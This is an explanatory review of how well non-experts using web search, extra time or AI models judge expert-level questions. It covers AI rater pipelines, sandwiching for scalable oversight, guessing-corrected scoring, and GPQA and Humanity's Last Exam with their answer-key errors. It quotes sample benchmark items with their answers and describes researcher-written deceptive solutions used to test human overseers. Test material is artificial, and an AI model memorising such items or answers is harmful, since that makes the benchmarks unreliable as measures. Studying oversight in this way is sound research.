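# Non-experts using web search and tools to judge expert-level questions

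## The task and how performance on it is measured

Non-experts regularly use the web to judge expert-level questions, which people trained in a field can usually answer and others usually cannot. Patients do this when they read about a diagnosis, litigants when they read about a deadline, and paid raters when they grade an AI system's answers. A non-expert is anyone without training in the question's field, including experts in other fields. Researchers have tried to measure how close web access, extra time and other tools bring non-experts to experts' judgments, and where non-experts still fall short.

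A rater might have to judge whether a chatbot has correctly named the main product when hydrogen bromide reacts with 3,3-dimethyl-1-butene, a small hydrocarbon with one double bond. The chatbot answers 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane and cites Markovnikov's rule, under which the hydrogen attaches to the double-bonded carbon that already has more hydrogens and the bromine attaches to the other. The rater looks up the rule, which is real and does lead to the chatbot's answer, but the answer is wrong. Partway through the reaction, a methyl group shifts to the neighbouring carbon because this produces a more stable intermediate, and the bromine attaches to the carbon that the methyl group left. The main product is therefore 2-bromo-2,3-dimethylbutane.

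The rater's attempt had five steps:

1. She words a query. "HBr alkene addition" brings up Markovnikov's rule. "Carbocation rearrangement" brings up the exception, but she would have to know the phrase in order to type it.
2. She chooses sources from the results: a revision site, a forum thread, a textbook chapter.
3. She has to understand what she reads, including what makes one intermediate more stable than another.
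4. She applies it to the case. Here that means noticing that the carbon next to the double bond carries no hydrogens, only methyl groups, so that a methyl group can move.
5. She decides, and states how confident she is.

In the example, her source was sound and she understood it, but she made one mistake in the query and another in applying what she found. She could not have detected either mistake from what she saw on the screen.

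### Where such verdicts go

AI companies collect verdicts like hers in bulk, to train models towards the answers that raters prefer and to test how good the models are. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that thousands of contractors help improve OpenAI's models. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, and the rules forbid even the reviewers who audit other contractors from using AI tools.

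These contractors sometimes rate answers outside their own field. GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies raters to Google, used to let them skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise for it. In December 2024, new guidance told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. That is a fair answer for formatting, but less so for the chemistry case, where the rater understands every sentence and still misses the methyl shift. Raters also complained to the Guardian that they had to assess medical answers they were not qualified to assess, under unreasonably short deadlines. SlashGear's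 *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* relays these complaints, and its writer, who has done such work, remembers similar deadlines.

The obvious remedy is to pay experts, and companies do. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mercor, which manages this kind of work for the large AI developers, has tens of thousands of experts who grade answers against rubrics they write after consulting others in their field. But some cost hundreds of dollars an hour, and experts' judgments can't be the standard where an AI system does better than the experts.

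Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. In one family of proposals, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Another breaks a hard task into pieces that a person can check, then combines the verdicts. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

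Researchers can study the problem with people and models that already exist. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe a design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. They choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts must get reliable answers from the model without experts' help or anything experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result. Non-experts with only a browser are a natural baseline for such experiments, because if search alone closed the gap with experts, there would be little need for more elaborate methods.

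### Who judges, and what they judge

The studies use four kinds of judge, and findings about one may not apply to the others. Laypeople are non-experts from the general public. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, for example, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 US adults to assess short written medical cases before and after an internet search. Non-experts trained in another field, such as physicists judging a biology question, lack the relevant knowledge but know how to read a technical paper. The non-experts in GPQA, a set of science questions written to be hard to answer with web search, come from this group. Students of the field know its vocabulary and some of its content. Experts have completed their training in the field, and most work in it.

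Some studies define the non-expert by performance instead of training. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) defines the non-expert as someone who cannot do the task, or oversee a model doing it, without assistance. This is reasonable for sandwiching, which needs people who lack something the model can supply, but it builds part of the result into the definition. Bowman and colleagues hired five people to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of examination questions from school to professional level. Working without the model, one of the five scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. The researchers excluded that person for this reason, so their unaided baseline describes only people who had already turned out not to know the answers. An estimate of how well an ordinary hired rater does would need to include the fifth person.

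Judges also face one of two tasks. They either answer a question themselves or decide whether to accept an answer supplied by an expert or an AI system. The chemistry rater had the second task. A supplied answer gives the judge terms to search for, but it can also sway the judge toward its conclusion. The share of supplied answers that are right also affects how scores should be read. If half are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 50%. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study of raters checking AI answers online, the AI system was right three times in four, so a rater could have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

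### Correcting for guesses

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tests, because a guesser gets half of all yes/no questions right and only a quarter of those with four options. The guessing-corrected score removes this difference. For questions with c options it is

(accuracy − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c).

Random guessing gives 0 on average, answering every question correctly gives 1, and a score below 0 means the person did worse than chance. If questions differ in the number of options, one can apply the formula to each question and average the results, as *MuseBench* (2026), a test of AI models' grasp of audiovisual art, does. A guess at a free-text answer is very unlikely to be correct, and *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian clinical rules, sets the chance of guessing correctly to 0.

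Suppose non-experts answer 90 of 200 four-option questions correctly, an accuracy of 45%. Their score corrected for guessing is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.27. Experts with 80% accuracy would score about 0.73. The non-experts seem to reach more than half of the expert level on raw accuracy, but a little over a third after the correction.

The formula treats every wrong answer as a failed blind guess. With four options, a blind guesser is wrong on average three times for every time she is right. The 110 wrong answers in the example therefore imply about 37 lucky guesses, which leaves 53 answers that the non-experts knew, and 53 out of 200 is again 0.27. Examiners have used this rule since Holzinger described it in 1924, in the form "right answers minus wrong answers divided by (c − 1)", where c is the number of options. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice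 Items*, collected 21 ways of marking such questions and found this to be the only one in which the relation between knowledge and expected score does not depend on the number of options, a property needed for comparing studies.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that every wrong answer is a blind guess. Kanzow and colleagues note that critics have long objected that most examinees know something and make informed guesses. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* points out that someone who can rule out two of four options has an even chance on the rest. Informed guesses like these make the corrected score overstate what people know for certain, while tempting wrong options make it too low. For example, two people might each know 30 answers out of 100 for certain. The first can always rule out two options on the remaining 70,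 gets about 35 of those right, and ends with 65% and a corrected score of 0.53. The second chooses a tempting wrong option on 40 questions and guesses blindly on 30, which adds 7 or 8 correct answers and gives a corrected score of about 0.17. Expert-level questions often have tempting wrong options (the Markovnikov product would be one), so a low corrected score may mean that people were misled, and a score near 0 does not show that they knew nothing.

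For ordinary examinations, Kanzow and colleagues recommend marking answers simply right or wrong and allowing for guessing in the pass mark. When everybody answers every question, correcting scores for guessing doesn't change the candidates' ranking, but it can make a score look less impressive. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) gave practising primary care physicians 14 yes/no questions in their own field, nearly all about treatments. The physicians got 62.3% right before any search, which is about 0.25 after correcting for guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

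### What a search changes

Net change is the share of answers that go from wrong to right after a search, minus the share that go from right to wrong. Suppose the non-experts with 90 right answers out of 200 search the web. Forty of their wrong answers become right (20%) and 24 of their right answers become wrong (12%). The net change is 8 percentage points, and accuracy rises from 45% to 53%. The net change would be the same if 16 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. Studies therefore need to report the two shares separately, since only the right-to-wrong share matters to a patient who started out right.

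The measured net gain from searching varies a good deal. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* examined 928 answers that consumers gave to health questions. After searching, 25.5% of the answers went from wrong to right and 4.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 21 percentage points. The physicians searched PubMed, the main index of medical research. When they used its ordinary search screen, 45 of their 220 answers went from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 11 percentage points.

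The net change from searching depends on how many answers start out wrong, because only wrong answers can be corrected. Consumers' larger net gain therefore does not show that they get twice as much out of searching as doctors do. McKibbon and colleagues gave each physician two questions they had answered correctly and two they had answered incorrectly, so about half the answers were wrong before the search. After searching, physicians corrected about 41% of their wrong answers and changed about 19% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held for the whole test, where 38% of answers were wrong, the net gain would be about 4 percentage points instead of 11.

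People also change their minds without searching. On questions the physicians answered twice without searching in between, 4.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.1% from wrong to right. Without such a comparison, researchers will attribute to the search some changes that would have happened anyway.

### Confidence, and the answer key

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right. A rater who says "80% sure" on 50 questions is well calibrated if 40 of those answers are right, and overconfident if 30 are. Researchers often summarize this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The rater with 40 right answers scores 0.16. The rater with 30 scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would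 have scored by saying "50%" every time. Good calibration doesn't require knowledge. Someone who answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the answers are useless.

Measuring calibration requires people to state probabilities, as raters did with a slider in the study by Recchia and colleagues, but many studies don't ask for them. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, Google search raised the students' accuracy from 63.6% to 76.2% and their confidence from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A point on that scale doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage, so the averages cannot show whether confidence rose too much.

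All of these measures rest on an answer key, the list of answers that a study counts as correct, and keys contain mistakes. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to put MMLU questions to human participants, and they found recurring formatting errors that the maintainers then had to fix. Even a correct key can penalize experts. McKibbon and colleagues took theirs from systematic reviews published in the first half of 2011 and tested the physicians that winter, so a doctor who relied on slightly older evidence would have lost marks.

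Errors in the answer key tend to bring the scores of experts and non-experts closer together. If 10 of 100 keyed answers are wrong, an expert who knows every answer scores 90%, while a person guessing among four options still scores 25%. A non-expert who switches from a wrongly keyed answer to the true one after searching may be counted as changing from right to wrong.

Flawed questions are difficult to identify. AusClinBench excludes any question that no model on its board answers correctly, on the assumption that such a question is unclear rather than hard, though the rule currently removes no questions. If applied to human non-experts, the same rule would remove both flawed questions and good search-resistant ones, which non-experts are expected to fail even with free web access. Experts who haven't seen the answer key need to answer the questions to tell the two kinds apart.

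## Science questions written to resist web search

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), published by Rein and seven colleagues in 2023, has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Unlike most examinations, it gives an idea of how outsiders with a browser would do, because the team had outsiders try it.

Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a UK government library of AI tests, gives a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The examinee has to pick an energy difference big enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state has no exact energy, but a spread of energies roughly ħ/τ wide, where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, the spread is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is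 larger.

A chemist or biologist could do that division as easily as a physicist, but would first have to find out that a lifetime limits how sharp an energy can be. The question contains none of the phrases that lead to the formula, such as "energy–time uncertainty" or "natural linewidth". As with "carbocation rearrangement" in the chemistry example, the useful search term is part of what the searcher doesn't know. Two of the wrong options, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, also repeat the exponents of the two lifetimes, which makes them attractive to anyone matching numbers.

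### Writing the questions and trying them out

An expert in the field wrote each question, explained the right answer and supplied wrong options that would look plausible to an outsider. Two other experts then answered it independently. Finally, non-experts who were highly trained in other fields answered it with unrestricted web access, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks, lists their accuracy as 34% and the experts' as 65%. The experts' figure rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are excluded.

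| | Accuracy | Guessing-corrected score | Questions known, out of 448, if all wrong answers were blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | 34% | 0.12 | about 54 |
| Experts | 65% | 0.53 | about 239 |
| Experts, recognised mistakes discounted | 74% | 0.65 | about 293 |

The non-experts' raw accuracy is a little over half the experts', but after the correction their score is less than a quarter of the experts'. That is a low score for half an hour of searching per question. The corrected score of 0.12 probably understates what the non-experts worked out, because the wrong options were meant to mislead them, though the experts faced the same options.

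The non-experts' 34% is also a score after searching. Without a score for the same people before they searched, we can't tell how much of their nine-point margin over chance came from the web, or how many right answers they abandoned because of what they found. GPQA therefore measures the gap that remains between experts and non-experts who can search, but not how much searching narrowed it.

Experts scored 65% on questions in their field, which is lower than one might expect. Discounting slips that they recognised afterwards raises this to 74%. The non-experts' 34% includes no such allowance, and non-experts are less able to recognise their mistakes after reading the explanation, so 65% is the fairer figure for comparing the two groups under test conditions. The 74% is more useful as a rough estimate of how often a second expert accepts the answer key. On that reading, about a quarter of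 the experts' answers disagreed with the key and the experts never accepted that they were wrong. They may have lacked knowledge of a neighbouring specialty, or the key may have been wrong.

### The Diamond subset

AI companies mostly quote results on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions. A question was included if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts who tried it answered it wrongly. This is a sensible way to collect hard questions with reliable answer keys, but because it selects questions that non-experts got wrong, their score on Diamond can't count as evidence that non-experts fail such questions.

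Filtering questions by whether non-experts answered them correctly can lower the non-experts' measured accuracy even when all the questions are equally hard. Suppose three non-experts try each question, and each has a 34% chance of getting any question right. By chance, about 73% of the questions will have at most one right answer out of three. If only those questions are kept, the non-experts' accuracy on them is about 20%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. A new group of non-experts with the same 34% chance would still score 34% on those questions.

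Real questions differ in difficulty, so a new group would probably fall somewhere between the two figures. We would have to test that group to find out where. Inclusion in Diamond is also weak evidence about any single question. If half of all non-experts can solve a question with a browser, at least two in a group of three will still fail it half the time.

The rule raises the experts' score as well as lowering the non-experts'. LabIndex lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. The usual description of the rule must be incomplete, because the figure would be 100% if every expert validator had to be right the first time. Even so, the 81.3% is inflated because it comes from questions that experts had already done well on. The full set of 448 questions gives a better measure of the gap between experts and non-experts.

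### Screening with models instead of people

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection of 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, in more than a hundred subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. About a quarter are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the rest need a short exact answer, so blind guessing earns very little. Contributors had to submit questions intended to resist a simple web lookup, but the screening was quite different from GPQA's.

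Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading AI models tried to answer it. All of them had to fail if the question required an exact answer, and all but one had to fail if it was multiple-choice. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The organisers instructed these reviewers to give the lowest score to anything they could find on the web. They estimated that each question would take three to five minutes to review, and did not require reviewers to check a solution in full if that would take longer than five.

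The organisers later looked for searchable questions that were still in the exam. They ran models with and without search tools and picked out the questions that a model got right only with search. People then inspected those questions and removed the ones that were easy to search for. The models scored about the same on the exam afterwards.

Phan and colleagues describe no trial on non-expert people, so the exam has no figure comparable to GPQA's 34%. A model with web search is an uncertain substitute for such people. It may miss a page that a patient person would find after twenty minutes. It can also search with technical terms from most fields, such as "natural linewidth", that an outsider wouldn't know, so it probably flags some questions that a person would have failed. Non-experts would very likely fail the resulting set of questions, but there is no measurement of how badly.

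Even if someone did run the trial, we would learn little about searching from some of these questions. The organisers accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, to cover knowledge that the web doesn't index. A non-expert may fail such a question because no source exists, not because they worded a query badly or misread a source.

### Why a hard test collects wrong keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer to a miskeyed question is marked wrong and the question passes the screen. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The screen then keeps 190 sound questions and essentially all of the 50 miskeyed ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

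Something like this seems to have happened with a set of medical questions that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled in *FindTheFlaws* for research on detecting errors. They chose 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, so that a version of GPT-4 had gotten 80% of them wrong by the official key and the answers did not appear on the first page of Google results. Two clinicians then answered each question with web access, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. No clinician agreed with the key more than 59% of the time, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician gave the keyed answer.

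Wrong answer keys can't explain all 97 cases. Most of the clinicians were based in the UK, while the questions assume American practice, and they were shown the model's answer, which was usually wrong. The questions may also have been hard. But the clinicians had medical training, half an hour and a browser, and if a layperson had given the same answers, a study would have recorded a failure to search well.

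GPQA's filter on non-experts has the same weakness, since a non-expert who finds the correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. But GPQA's Diamond subset also required experts to reach the keyed answer independently, which removes most of the wrong keys that the non-expert filter lets through. For this check, Humanity's Last Exam had only the few minutes that reviewers spent on each question.

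### Auditing the keys

The audits support this, at least in approximate size. Recchia and colleagues had 20 validators, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, review all 198 Diamond questions. They marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question's author. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had already expressed doubt. The true number may be higher because the new validators worked from a version of the author's own solution, and it is easier to agree with a worked answer than to derive a different one. LabIndex reports that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, an estimate it attributes to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

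*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses statistics to find suspect questions without relying on subject experts. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is, and how able each test-taker is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question is suspect if strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The method flags six of the 165 Diamond questions to which it was applied. One of them asks which of several data-handling problems in genomics most commonly cause errors that are difficult to spot, which seems like a question competent people might answer differently.

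But on all six questions, weak models guess more or less at random while strong models choose the same tempting option that the key marks wrong. A well-made trap would produce this pattern as readily as an incorrect key. The audit treats GPQA's keys as correct when it scores its own method, on the ground that non-experts can't reliably adjudicate them. The auditors had better statistics than the hired raters but, like them, lacked the expertise to settle the answers.

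The rates are several times higher for Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers' final audit, on a sample of 200 questions, found a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement with the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reviewed 99 physics questions in 2026 and found that 16 of them (16%) had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one good answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles assumed. The key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a non-expert who looked it up could find a respectable source for the number the key doesn't use.

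FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, judged the biology and chemistry questions more harshly in 2025. Using human reviewers and AI-assisted analysis of the published literature, it found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and got about 18%. They argue that the difference comes mainly from how many people look at each question. Their own figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as wrong. Several reviewers and a reply from the question's author can resolve some objections, because someone remembers a decades-old paper that settles the matter.

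That is a reasonable defence of the key, but if a specialist reviewer could fail to find the paper that justifies an answer, a non-expert has little hope of finding it. The organisers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, not a perfect answer, and that they had to explain this to reviewers. Non-experts would need to know this too, since the articles they find may not fully support any of the options.

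Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They certified 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The standard for certification was conservative, and the 19 kinds of defect include notation errors and gaps in the explanation that don't affect the answer, so a question could fail even if its answer was correct. After the repairs, the accuracy of eight AI models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose statement or answer had been faulty, and by 7 to 10 points over the whole exam. Models helped check the questions and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions, so some of the gain may come from revised answers that are closer to what models tend to say.

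### What a wrong key does to the gap

Wrong answer keys narrow GPQA's measured gap between experts, who scored 65%, and non-experts, who scored 34%. If 8% of the 448 keys are wrong, experts never choose a wrongly keyed answer, and non-experts choose one as often as random guessing would, then experts would have scored about 71% on the correctly keyed questions and non-experts about 35%. The true gap would be 36 points instead of the measured 31. The error rate may well be higher than 8%, because the 448 questions did not all have to pass Diamond's filter.

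In Diamond the error can go the other way. A wrong answer key survived there only if experts independently made the same mistake as the question writer. On those questions, experts get credit for repeating their field's mistaken view, while a non-expert who finds the true answer in a more recent source gets none. There can't be many such questions among the 198.

### When the model outscores the experts

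GPQA Diamond is no longer a hard test for AI. Vellum, which sells AI development tools, reports a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its review of the results in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Vals AI, an outside evaluator, gets similar figures for other models. Its *GPQA Diamond* had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% on September 1, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

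Astra's score of 96% on 198 questions means it missed about eight, roughly as many as Recchia and colleagues marked unreliable, though they may not be the same questions. At this level, a disagreement between the model and the key is about as much evidence of a flaw in the key as of a mistake by the model. If the 8% estimate of invalid questions is right, Astra matches the key on at least half of them. This suggests either that "invalid" includes questions whose keyed answer is still the best guess, or that the model has learned answers from a test that has been public for three years.

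Astra now scores well above the 81.3% listed for the expert validators, a figure that already overstated the experts' accuracy. Sandwiching requires a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, and no leading model does so on these questions any longer. The fixed answer key can still replace the experts as grader, but a non-expert who accepted every one of Astra's answers without searching the web would be right 96% of the time, leaving only about eight questions on which her own judgment could improve her score.

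Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the errors themselves. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft a deceptive solution to each Diamond question, then asked their experts to make the error subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to look up formulas and use a calculator. The experts rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 drafts.

Rerunning the original trial would be harder today. GPQA's non-experts had unrestricted web access in 2023, but the same rule now would let them paste the question into a chatbot that gets 96% of Diamond right, so the result would measure the chatbot's accuracy.

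## What more time and more tools add

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology questions and compared those who could use only the web with those who also had leading AI models of mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The web-only participants had to search in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries that Google otherwise shows above its links.

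Ten participants had no science or engineering background and had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the longer tasks, typically one task each in one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

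### Ninety minutes with a browser

On two tests, VCT and HPCT, novices with web access but no AI scored 5.1% and 10.4%, while experts with the same access scored 22.2% and 31.0%. The novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each question, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Each question in these tests lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would solve about 6% of the questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten, so 5.1% may be little better than guessing. The format also magnifies differences in accuracy between people. If every question had five statements, someone who judged 55% of statements correctly would solve about 5% of the questions, and someone who judged 74% correctly would solve about 22%.

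These scores come from few answers by few people. Two participants answered each of the 60 questions from VCT. If one of the two worked without AI, 5.1% amounts to three right answers, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 14%. Even 14% is well below the experts' score, but the sample is too small to read much into the difference between 5.1% and 10.4%.

The web-only scores stayed largely flat from one checkpoint to the next, though at 5% they had plenty of room to rise. The novices may have learned something that the all-or-nothing marking hid, and any quick gains would have come before the first checkpoint at 30 minutes. Still, the result suggests that GPQA's non-experts, who spent a little over half an hour per question, would not have caught up with the experts with more time.

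Participants' notes give some idea of how they spent their time. One wrote that the resources she found were "far too complex for me to understand", and that she had mostly eliminated answers instead of studying the scenario. Another lacked the background to narrow the search and had to "dive in" and sift through papers. A third found one diagram more helpful than everything she had read.

### When extra time pays

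More time seems to help when the only difficulty is finding something. BrowseComp, a test for AI search agents, consists of questions about obscure facts that can be identified from a chain of clues, such as the name of a school that held certain events in certain years. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a newer set in the same style, which excludes every question that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes. A separate group, who had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question, solved 31%. Some of those people may have been quick or lucky, but the longer search probably accounts for part of the 31%.

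*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of the same kind, capped each search at 30 minutes. Of 60 questions, people answered 9 correctly and 7 incorrectly. They ran out of time without answering the other 44, and knew they had failed on those. A candidate answer in a puzzle like this either fits all the clues or doesn't, so a searcher can tell whether to keep going. The chemistry rater who found Markovnikov's rule had no such signal, and another hour would have helped only if something had made her doubt her answer.

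People spend longer on questions they find hard, so comparing quick answers with slow ones is an unreliable way to judge whether more time helps. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) timed 117 medical residents on written cases. The residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on wrong ones, but hurrying would not necessarily have made them more accurate. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that crowd workers' accuracy rose with time on some items, fell on others and stayed level on the rest.

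Assigning people a time limit avoids this problem, at least if they use the time. *Diagnostic Errors* describes a trial that gave one group of medical trainees 15 minutes for a set of cases and another group 30. The groups made about the same number of errors, but the 30-minute group spent only 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 for the other group. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 60, 90 or 120 seconds to answer questions about a passage. Longer limits raised accuracy only slightly, and helped most when judges had only the passage to read, without arguments about it. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* argues for generous limits because students who spend longer on difficult questions may do better. But those students have studied the subject, so they have knowledge to draw on while they think.

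### With the key paper supplied

On the 13-hour task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the paper that the task depended on, and up to two hours to study it. Fifteen people took part. Those without AI averaged 58.2% and those with AI 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other seven tests, the novices with AI did better. The researchers think AI didn't help on this task because participants who already had the paper needed to read rather than search.

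If they are right, web-only novices fail mainly because they can't find the right source, and they can use it reasonably well once they have it. That would be encouraging, since other people can help them find sources. But the people who did this task had science or engineering backgrounds, unlike the ten who took the multi-select tests. They also had many hours, and graders gave them credit for partial answers. Comparing the 58.2% with the 5.1% therefore doesn't show how much the paper helped.

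A comparison with the study's coding tasks is more useful, because the same kind of people did them without a supplied paper. On one of these tasks, participants scored 16.7% with the web and 77.8% with AI. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero. So a technical background alone doesn't remove the AI's advantage. This supports the researchers' explanation only weakly, because models are good at writing code and might have helped even if everyone had had the right paper. A cleaner experiment would give web-only novices the key source on a random half of the questions and let them search for it on the rest.

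### With an AI model

Novices with AI scored 27.7% on VCT and 41.3% on HPCT, higher than the experts without AI. Across all the tests, AI access raised the novices' adjusted accuracy by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to over 17%. The "4.16× more accurate" reported by Zhang and colleagues is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

The models often did better still when they worked alone:

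| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT, a third multi-select test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, a biology research test | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The best model is a harsh standard, since a participant couldn't know in advance which model would score highest. But participants had the web and could compare several models, while the models answered these tests from a single prompt. The one clear win for people, on Humanity's Last Exam, is fragile. It comes from at most 18 questions, so their lead over the best model is about one answer, and a few participants came across exam questions posted in full online.

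A person who overrides a more accurate model can do worse than the model alone, even if she is fairly good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose the model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and she overrides 20 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones. If only 10% of her replacements for the wrong answers are right, which is about the accuracy of web-only novices on HPCT, she gains 2 right answers and loses 10, and ends at 42%. In general, if her replacements for wrong answers are right with probability r, she has to reject more than 1/r wrong answers for every right one to improve on the model's accuracy. That means more than ten at 10%, but only a little over three for an expert whose replacements were right 31% of the time.

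She could avoid the loss by accepting everything the model says, and participants in the study who deferred more did tend to score better. But then her verdict would only repeat the model's answer and be worthless as a check on it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants novices to supervise stronger systems. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed doubt over which of several models to believe. One who got conflicting answers from two models did outside research, which was sensible but put her back in the position of the web-only group.

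Non-experts are less able to improve on a model's answers as models get better. Suppose a non-expert caught all eight or so of GPT-6 Astra's misses on GPQA Diamond and replaced them with answers that were right 34% of the time, the overall accuracy of GPQA's non-experts. She would gain fewer than three right answers on average, and overriding three of the model's correct answers would cancel that gain.

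Similar losses occur well beyond biology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. In an exploratory comparison, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so raters hired online may also gain less.

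An earlier conventional review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a loss of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss vanished when the 2024 review counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 synthesis finds the loss again in a mostly later set of studies, which weakens the case for optimism about newer systems.

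Better answers to questions also don't guarantee better practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while carrying out laboratory procedures over 39 four-hour sessions. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) and four of the 77 with it (5.2%) completed the core sequence of procedures. Those with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

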